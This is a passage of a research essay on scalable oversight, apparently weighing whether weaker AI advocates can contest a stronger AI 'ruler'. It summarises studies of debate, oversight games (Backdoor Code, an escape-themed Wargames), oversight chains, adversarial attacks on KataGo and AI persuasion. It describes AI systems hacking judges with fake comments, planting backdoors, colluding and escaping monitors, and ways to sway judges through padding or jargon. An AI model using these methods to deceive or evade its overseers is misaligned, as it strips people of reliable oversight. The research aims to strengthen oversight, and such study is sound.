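A length limit would suit the objection to the water plan, because an advocate can say in well under 150 words that 6,000 people have no meters, that the true peak is 9 million litres, and that the addresses are on an attached list. The limit should also apply to the ruler's reply, or the ruler could exploit the same preference for long arguments. For errors that take longer to explain, the judge could allow more space once the advocate names a specific claim to check. Neither team tested this exception, and an advocate trained to win would probably learn to ask for it every time.

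Two other plausible changes did badly in the DeepMind experiments. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Telling the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a rapid decline. So giving a council two plans to choose from, or requiring the ruler to number its paragraphs, may be a poor substitute for an opponent.

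A council could also stop the ruler from training on the judges' verdicts. The ruler would then find it harder to learn the judges' weaknesses, but also harder to learn from correct objections. If the council instead retrained or replaced the judges, the ruler could still learn from those objections. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier improved because the team showed it the tricks from earlier rounds, and a council could similarly show its judges old decisions once it knew how they had turned out.

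The DeepMind team used only mathematics problems, which have definite answers, and its normal judge was not much weaker than the solver. The critic was no weaker than the solver, because one model played both roles and the critic could use whatever the solver learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides try to win, and that systems whose aims were already bad could collude to fool the judge. An advocate built on a separate model might be less likely to collude with the ruler, but it would not improve automatically when the ruler did.

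The DeepMind team tried critics that stayed fixed while the solver trained. In these preliminary tests, the solver did no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. By contrast, according to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that training the critic added little, but Gould's team simulated training by selecting the best of many attempts. If the DeepMind result holds for rulers, people would have to keep retraining their advocates as long as the ruler kept learning.

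## Oversight games and Go between unequal players

Retraining keeps an advocate useful only if it stays close enough to the ruler to win sometimes. Chess players measure this kind of distance with the Elo rating, a score from wins and losses that predicts how often one player beats another. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used it to estimate how often a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They call the overseer the "Guard" and the system it oversees the "Houdini". If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning a game is

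P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

The number 400 is a convention from chess. The formula gives these chances:

| Rating gap | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker side wins one game in eleven. Whether that is enough depends on what a single win achieves. Suppose a ruler's plans for a region contain ten flaws, and an advocate has an independent one-in-eleven chance of getting each one corrected. It will get at least one corrected 61% of the time, but all ten only about once in 26 billion times. A 61% chance of correcting at least one flaw is a useful check if one proven flaw sends the whole set of plans back for review, but if each flaw harms a different town, about nine of the ten towns get no help. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, since an advocate that can't follow the ruler's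 rainfall model will miss every flaw that depends on it.

### Separate ratings for each role

Engels and colleagues gave each AI model two ratings in every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because overseeing a system and getting past an overseer are different tasks. Chess players need only one rating because both sides follow the same rules. The researchers compared the two ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They concede that this measure is imperfect because the votes may partly reflect what people like.

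The team expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, rise steadily through a middle range, and flatten again once the model could not play any better. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns counting aloud, one to four numbers at a time, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Extra intelligence doesn't help against a player who knows this and goes first, just as extra speed doesn't help a ruler in the halving search for a false step. The team had AI models write programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern.

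A game's rules can also give the Guard a head start. If the head start is worth 400 points, a Guard with 400 points less general ability still wins half the time. Putting the burden of proof on the ruler might give weaker advocates a similar head start, although the team did not measure how large it would be.

The outcome also depends on how much each side's rating in the game rises with its general ability. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to the Guard's rating but only a quarter of a point to the Houdini's. If both systems improve by 400 points, the gap in general ability stays the same, but the Guard gains 300 points on the Houdini in the game. A Guard that won 9% of games before would then win 36%. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from improvement than the Houdini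 does.

### Four games with AI overseers

The team measured these differences in four games, using 14 language models available in early 2025 (13 in two of the games).

| Game | Guard | Houdini | Effect of more general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers looking for a hidden enemy | The hidden enemy | Both improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge choosing between two answers | The two debaters | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change |
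| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looking for a planted fault in a program | The model that planted it | Both improve, the reviewer only slightly |
| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which is trying to escape | The monitor improves, the AI hardly changes |

In the debate game, the overseer was the judge, whereas an advocate would be a debater. The Houdini model supplied both debaters, so a more capable model argued better for both the right and the wrong answer. Against a ruler, only the ruler's side would have the extra skill. The result suggests that a town benefits from a more capable judge, but it gives no evidence about a debater weaker than its opponent. It also comes from four small sets of 20 questions, and on one of them more capable judges did barely better than less capable ones.

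Backdoor Code is closer to an advocate's job, because the reviewer looks for a flaw in another system's work. The reviewers started with an advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest reviewers. More capable Houdinis did better because they more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. That is encouraging for a weak reviewer, but Engels and colleagues say the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. The reviewer also only had to say whether a program contained a fault, whereas an advocate must show a judge where it is.

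Wargames is the weakest evidence of the four. Another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the fictional AI had escaped, so the outcome depended on what the narrator found plausible.

### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, people could try using a series of them. A system they already trust checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on until the last overseer is nearly as capable as the system at the top. Engels and colleagues call this "nested scalable oversight". Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

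The table applies their formula to an 800-point gap in general ability, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game.

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Success in an even game | Success if the Guard has a 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

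In an even game, the chain lowers the Guard's chance of success, because the Guard is still more likely to lose than win at each link and has to win more times. With a head start, the Guard can become the favourite at each link, and a chain of four links raises its overall chance from 9% to 33%. Beyond four, each added link creates more risk of failure than it removes.

Engels and colleagues estimated the best chain's chance of success in their own games across a gap of 400 points at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

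These are predictions from straight lines fitted to the results, since the team did not build any chains. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but if an early overseer approves a system with a hidden bad aim, that system may approve others like it.

A chain of AI systems could help people get an advocate nearly as strong as the ruler without simply trusting that it is honest. The town's small system would check a better one, which would check a better one still, and the last would argue against the ruler. People would need intermediate systems that the ruler doesn't control, and they would have to extend the chain whenever the ruler improved. Engels and colleagues point out that the risk builds up with repetition. If people rebuilt the chain every year and it worked 99% of the time, the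 chance that it had never failed would fall to 50% after 69 years.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

In Go, a program that loses to amateurs has beaten one far stronger than any human player. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board than their opponent. They capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

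Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attack lost every game. A new attacker trained against this version found a more serious weakness.

The new attacker begins with a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside, but it often fails to do so in time. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring, when it is too late to save the game.

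The table shows how often this attacker won against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any person once it examines more than about 128 positions a move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

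Examining 10 million positions a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Examining more positions helped KataGo but did not stop it from making losing moves. The team took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won, and let it examine a billion positions. It chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker itself plays badly. The team put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the team also beat it. Letting it search more than 600 positions per move did not help and may have hurt.

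The attacker had less general skill and computing power than KataGo, but it had unusual access to its opponent. It could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see how the network would respond, though it could not read the network's internal settings. It used this access in both training and games to predict KataGo's replies. It trained on about a million games, mostly against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

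People can exploit the same weakness without this computing. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on the public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people later used the attack on several other top programs. The attacking program did much worse when it faced programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

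This is the most encouraging part of the experiment for an advocate. The weakness took a million games to find, but someone who has played Go for a few months can see how KataGo should have saved the ring. An expert can learn the attack from game records and use it elsewhere. Similarly, a town that found a recurring mistake in a ruler's plans could explain it to other towns, so their advocates would not have to find it themselves.

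### Why a single rating misses such wins

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, they predict that A will beat C. KataGo easily beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. If the amateur's rating were 400 points above the attacker's, and KataGo's 2,000 points above the amateur's, the formula would predict that the attacker beats KataGo about once in a million games. The attacker actually won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. The three results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so no set of single ratings can predict them all.

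Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Czarnecki and co-authors that cycles like this become rarer as players of real games become more skilled. KataGo was already far above human level, yet it still lost to a narrow specialist.

Engels and colleagues' separate ratings do not solve this problem. They allow a model to be better in one role than in the other, but within each role they still predict results from a single number. The 9% estimate could therefore be much too low for an advocate that specialises in one of the ruler's weaknesses. An advocate that knew only how to look for people missing from official records would be useless in most disputes, but it might win the dispute about the town's water. People would need many such specialists and a way to tell which one to send.

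Like KataGo, the judge that DeepMind's solver fooled with fake comments stayed fixed while another system trained against it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 the attacker lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move.

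Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against an attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. They trained new attackers against each defence, with these results:

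| Defence | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's computing | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

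The last attacker's share is high because the vision transformer had little training and the attacker inherited most of its training from the original attack. The attacker's extra training used less computing than the defender's.

Most of the new attacks still relied on rings. The differences between the rings were subtle to people, and an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, but the defended programs did not apply what they had learned about one kind of ring to the next. Only the attacker in the first row did not use a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recovering them.

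The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when the defender examined 4,096 positions a move instead of 512. But the nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 positions a move, the defended version lost 66% of its games to the original.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing if the attack doesn't change. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, but a newly trained attacker could usually beat that defender, at least when the defender searched very little. So whichever side had trained most recently tended to win. This fits the DeepMind team's preliminary finding that a critic that stays fixed while the solver trains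 is of little use.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method causes the weakness, because a different type of network had it too. KataGo learns by playing itself, and an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may never play the moves that would expose a shared mistake. If they are right, an AI ruler that tests its plans only against copies of itself could miss its own mistakes for the same reason.

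In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues combined the usual type of network with a transformer. They report that this hybrid handled the ring positions better than a standard network of similar size but was still vulnerable. They suggest that a program that keeps learning while attackers probe it might do better, but they did not test one.

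### What an advocate would need

The Go attacker faced a fixed opponent. A ruler might also stay the same between updates, giving an advocate some time to study it, or it might learn from every appeal it lost. If the ruler wants correction, learning from appeals is good for the public, even though it makes the advocate's old objection useless. For example, after losing the appeal over the town's pumps, the ruler would count private wells everywhere. But KataGo's repairs suggest the lesson might be too narrow. The ruler could learn to count houses with private wells and still leave out a campsite that pumps from the river.

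The attacker also had about a million practice games. An advocate that contested one decision a day would need more than 2,700 years to get that much practice. It could learn much faster if the law gave it access to a copy of the ruler's planning system. The advocate could then invent thousands of towns with different mixes of meters, wells and reservoirs, and look for the ones where the plan left people without water. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding such cases with less computation. It searches for situations in which an AI player does badly, and it doesn't need to train an attacker first.

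Practice helps an advocate only if it can tell when it has won. A Go program can count the points at the end of each game without having to persuade anyone. A simulation could similarly count the households without water, if both sides accepted the simulation. There is no such count for whether closing village schools will drive families away. Even in Go, people argued about the first attack. Human players usually agree on which stones are lost before they count, and by that custom KataGo's pass could look reasonable. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under the computer rules they used, and that they had switched off its optional features for more human-like play. An advocate that relied on an unusual reading of a rule could expect the same argument, and a judge would have to decide it.

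Both Go players see the whole board, while a ruler may hold records the advocate has never seen. The attacker also plays half the moves, so it can lead KataGo into making rings that are very rare in ordinary games, but an advocate usually gets a finished plan and has to find a mistake already in it. The Go results show that a system far above human level can make mistakes a novice would avoid, but not that it makes them often when nobody is trying to cause them.

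Some people could set traps for a ruler, however. A landowner who supplies data about wells and rainfall could manipulate the data so that the ruler's plan raises the value of his land. If anyone could practise on a copy of the ruler's planning system, the landowner could use it to find out which false figures work. A town might therefore give access only to registered advocates and require them to report any weakness they found. Wang and colleagues similarly gave records of their attacker's games to KataGo's main developer, David Wu, to use in training KataGo.

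## Human and AI judges of debates

Unlike a Go program, an advocate that can demonstrate a flaw must still convince whoever decides. Researchers usually test this step with questions that have known answers. They show a judge arguments for two answers and count how often the judge picks the right one.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. Both human and AI judges chose the right answer more often after a debate, and they did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But the quotations may explain much of the benefit. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and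 colleagues (2024) point out that judges in Khan's experiment did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. When only the debaters could read the source text, most judges answered better after a debate than unaided. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did not improve, and every judge did best when it read the text itself. A council that can get the ruler's records should therefore read them instead of relying on the passages each side selects.

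On questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped a little or not at all. Gemma 7B and the judge that was as strong as the debaters both did worse after a debate than on their own. Debate beat consultancy, but consultancy was easy to beat because the unopposed consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

A ruler would normally defend a plan it believes in. Kenton and colleagues studied this case by selecting debates in which the main debater argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, it convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. Their overall accuracy did not improve, and it fell on questions about a text hidden from the judges.

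An advocate can still be worth having even if it makes the council less accurate. Suppose 95 of a ruler's 100 plans are sound, and a council without an advocate accepts them all. If an advocate persuades the council to reject three of the five bad plans and five of the good ones, the council's accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. But the town is better off if the harm from an average bad plan is more than 5/3 of the benefit from an average good one.

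Kenton's team also read 24 debates that its strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often already identified the flaw in the other side's argument. An advocate can therefore correctly point out a flaw and still lose. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Half of them involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour, and in two more it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

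### Debaters of unequal strength

In most of these experiments, one model argues both sides, so only the judge is weaker. Few researchers have matched a weaker debater against a stronger one, and their results only partly show whether a weaker advocate can effectively contest a more capable ruler.

Kenton and colleagues paired five debaters of different strengths in 512 debates with one speech from each side. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. Stronger models tended to have higher ratings, and every model had a higher rating when it defended the right answer. The team published the ratings as charts but did not state how often a stronger debater won with the wrong answer.

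In these ratings, the outcome depends on whether being right is worth more points than the ruler's advantage in persuasiveness. The team used the Elo formula with 500 in place of the usual 400. If being right is worth 100 points and the ruler is 300 points more persuasive than the advocate, an advocate with the right answer is 200 points behind and wins about 28% of the time. If the ruler were only 50 points more persuasive, the advocate would win about 56% of the time. These point values are invented, and nobody has measured how much being right is worth in a dispute over a government plan. Khan and colleagues found that it was worth more as debaters became more persuasive, but Kenton's team saw no clear trend.

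Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, paired AI experts of unequal ability on very difficult questions. They kept 620 cases in which the two experts disagreed and one was right. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in about 64% of these cases and GPT-4o in about 36%. The other pair, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, was similarly unequal. The judges were small models that could answer only about 20% of the questions on their own.

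| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| A debate between the experts | 49.2% |
| Each expert's separate argument | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

A judge who always believed the stronger expert would have scored 64.6%, higher than any figure in the table, but would have rejected every correct answer from the weaker expert. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an advocate gets a fair hearing.

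In the joint procedure, the experts look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, so the outcome depended on which expert gave way. Jiang and colleagues' figures for each kind of move imply that when GPT-4o held the right answer, it abandoned it in about 86% of its turns, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o abandoned wrong answers just as readily, so it seems to have given way whether or not it was right. In the other pair, the weaker expert also abandoned right answers more often than its partner (59% compared with 27%).

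A ruler that wants correction might do well to discuss a disagreement with an advocate instead of debating it. But the advocate would have to be much more stubborn than GPT-4o, or it would drop its objection about the pumps as soon as the ruler replied confidently. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both experts are honest, and say a dishonest one would threaten their procedure as much as it threatens debate.

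### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A council that assumes the meter records cover the whole town favors the ruler before hearing any arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people who start with a mistaken assumption like this. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical subjects. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three speeches of at most 100 words. The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five conditions.

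Among people who read a debate and then judged the point debated, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident. Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a related point. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% for the answers people gave before reading, but the difference was not statistically significant.

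The improvement among people who judged the debated point is significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. They ended at 57.6%, about nine points above the people who had a single adviser. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, that gap could be due to chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues add that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they needed long reasoning, and that no outside experts checked the statements.

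People who were more confident in their verdicts were more often right. Across the people who judged debates alone or later discussed them in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right. This rose to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only about a quarter of the judges did so. A council could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further investigation, although a persuasive ruler might make judges confident in wrong verdicts.

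The same debates had very different effects on AI judges:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Results were also mixed when the team instructed the AI judges to begin with a false belief. Misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved from 4% to 20% right answers, while misinformed GPT-5.2 judges fell from 17% to 6%. These judges may have been following the instruction to hold the belief rather than weighing the arguments.

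Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges already knew most of the relevant facts, so they had little to learn from it. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These findings are encouraging for an advocate whose main advantage is an address list that nobody else has, but less so for one that only reasons about facts the judge already has.

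An honest advocate may have another advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro and others, reports that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But a ruler that believes in a mistaken plan would have the same advantage. The AI debaters also tended to prefer the side that agreed with the judge, so an advocate may need training to tell a council what it doesn't want to hear.

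### Winning through presentation

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. DeepMind's solver learned to do this in training by inserting fake comments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in presentation could have a similar effect on people.

The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had the same evidence. The team then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: relying on the judge's first impressions, padding the speeches, using faulty logic, or adding jargon. The side with the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. 369 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit.

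The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, so judges who would have split evenly would instead split about 59 to 41. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for padding, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any single one.

The team had first tried the debates on six AI models and kept only those in which the trick persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none. A trick chosen without such a test might have less effect. But a ruler could run the same test on copies of the judge, with far more than two versions of each trick.

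Liu and colleagues also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out that a speech was padded or its logic faulty. The experiment therefore shows that people fall for these tricks when nobody exposes them, but it doesn't show how well an advocate could protect a judge by exposing them.

Noticing a trick seems to have protected some judges. After the verdict, 88 people correctly identified which side had used one. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

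Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The difference may depend on how these stories were written, but it is worth testing whether judges do better when a council asks them to name the record behind each claim they accept. In the water case, the ruler had no record to support the number of people without meters.

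Speaking order may matter too. The judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories themselves could explain the gap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports an advantage for the second speaker, while Kenton's team found that letting one debater answer the other within a round made no significant difference to accuracy. A council doesn't need to settle the question if both sides submit their speeches at the same time and half the judges read them in reverse order.

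### How persuasive a single AI can be

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the gap in persuasiveness between AI and humans. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did paid research beforehand and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for a second study after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

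| Human persuader | Effect of the human, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from how much information it could supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is another reason to hold the ruler and the advocate to the same short limits. An AI advocate could write as quickly as the ruler, so the study is better evidence of how much a ruler could sway an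 unprotected judge than of how far it would outperform an AI advocate.

The limits would have to be strict. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, roughly halving the length of the AI's messages did not detectably weaken their effect. Neither did telling people that the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning to the council may achieve little. Removing the facts did weaken the effect. Beliefs then changed by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 9.1 when people were warned but the facts remained.

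In those conversations, facts helped people abandon false beliefs. But facts can also support a bad plan. A ruler could truthfully tell the council how many meters it had read, how carefully it had checked them and how much spare capacity the pipeline would have for the people those meters cover. The council would learn something from each statement but still wouldn't know about the 6,000 people the meters don't cover.

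Hackenburg and colleagues had only one persuader in each conversation, and there seems to be no direct test of how much an opposing speaker would reduce the AI's effect. The closest evidence comes from two experiments with judges. Kenton's AI judges accepted fewer wrong answers when the main debater had an opponent, and Carro's human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after advice from one side. In both experiments, the opponent was as capable as the AI it opposed.

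### When a fact check helps the liar

A judge who doubts both sides might ask someone to check the facts. In April 2026, a researcher tested this with debates about three imaginary continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had a full description of the continent, argued about questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy. The judge had no description, but could ask a third copy whether the text supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

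| Checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, larger judge | Dishonest side's wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was a copy of the debaters' model, and the smaller judge had eight billion parameters. A few fact checks made both judges worse.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, that judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest side, and the checker had called it false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The checker should have answered that the text didn't address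 the claim, but it answered no, which damaged the honest side's case.

The smaller judge mostly failed for the other reason. In about 80% of its cases, it checked an irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, found it was true, and so trusted that side's conclusion.

Both mistakes could easily happen in the water case. If the advocate says that 6,000 people have no meters and the town register lists 5,940, a checker might mark the claim false, although the pipeline would still be too small. If the ruler says that its records cover every metered household, the checker will mark this true, and the council may conclude that the ruler has counted everyone.

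This small test used models that were weak by 2026 standards, and the row for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. It doesn't show that fact checks are harmful in general. In Khan's debates, the tool checked every quotation, so a judge couldn't be misled by its choice of which one to check. With only one or two checks, that choice matters a great deal. A council could let each side choose a claim for checking and explain what follows if it is true. It could also let the advocate correct 6,000 to 5,940 before anyone treats the error as decisive. Neither rule has been tested in an experiment like this one.

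### What panels and votes can repair

Carro and colleagues recalculated their results as if small groups of human judges had voted. The majority was right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure in the human experiments. Talking the debate over in groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

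Voting helps because separate judges make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but it makes things worse when something pushes most of the judges towards the wrong answer. Suppose the judges vote independently and each has a 57.6% chance of being right, as after Carro's debates. If the ruler finds a trick that moves each judge 8.6 points towards the wrong answer, the same shift that Liu's team measured, each judge's chance falls to 49%, and a majority of an odd number of judges is less likely to be right than one judge alone.

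| Judges | Majority is right, without the trick | Majority is right, with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 11 | 70% | 47% |
| 101 | 94% | 42% |

Adding a hundred judges makes a panel's majority almost certain to be right if each judge is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes errors more likely if each judge leans the other way. A panel can therefore correct careless mistakes but not a bias that most of its members share. Before adding judges, a town would need to know that each one is right more than half the time on cases the ruler has chosen to argue, which past cases may not show.

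Carro's team formed panels of three or seven AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and gave some copies true general beliefs and others false ones. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. When three copies had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% even on panels where most members began with true beliefs.

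The copies mostly gave in to the majority, and a lone judge was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of three, lone judges gave up right answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time. In panels that mixed several companies' models, the pattern reversed, with figures of 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models made the difference. The team didn't test voting in mixed panels.

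For a human council, the evidence favours separate, written verdicts over a discussion that ends in agreement. If the council uses AI judges, they should come from several developers and not from the ruler's model family. Kenton's team noticed that its Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that the judges preferred the style of their own model family. If judges related to the ruler had the same preference, an advocate built on a different model would start every hearing at a disadvantage, and adding more such judges would make this worse.

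## AI agents of unequal strength bargaining for people

An advocate that expects to lose before a judge could try to strike a deal with the ruler instead. The outcome is then whatever the two agents agree on, and nobody decides who is right. Researchers have tested bargaining more directly than debate, because several experiments matched a weaker agent against a stronger one. But the agents in these experiments were buying and selling, so either side could refuse a bad offer.

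### Haggling over cars and houses

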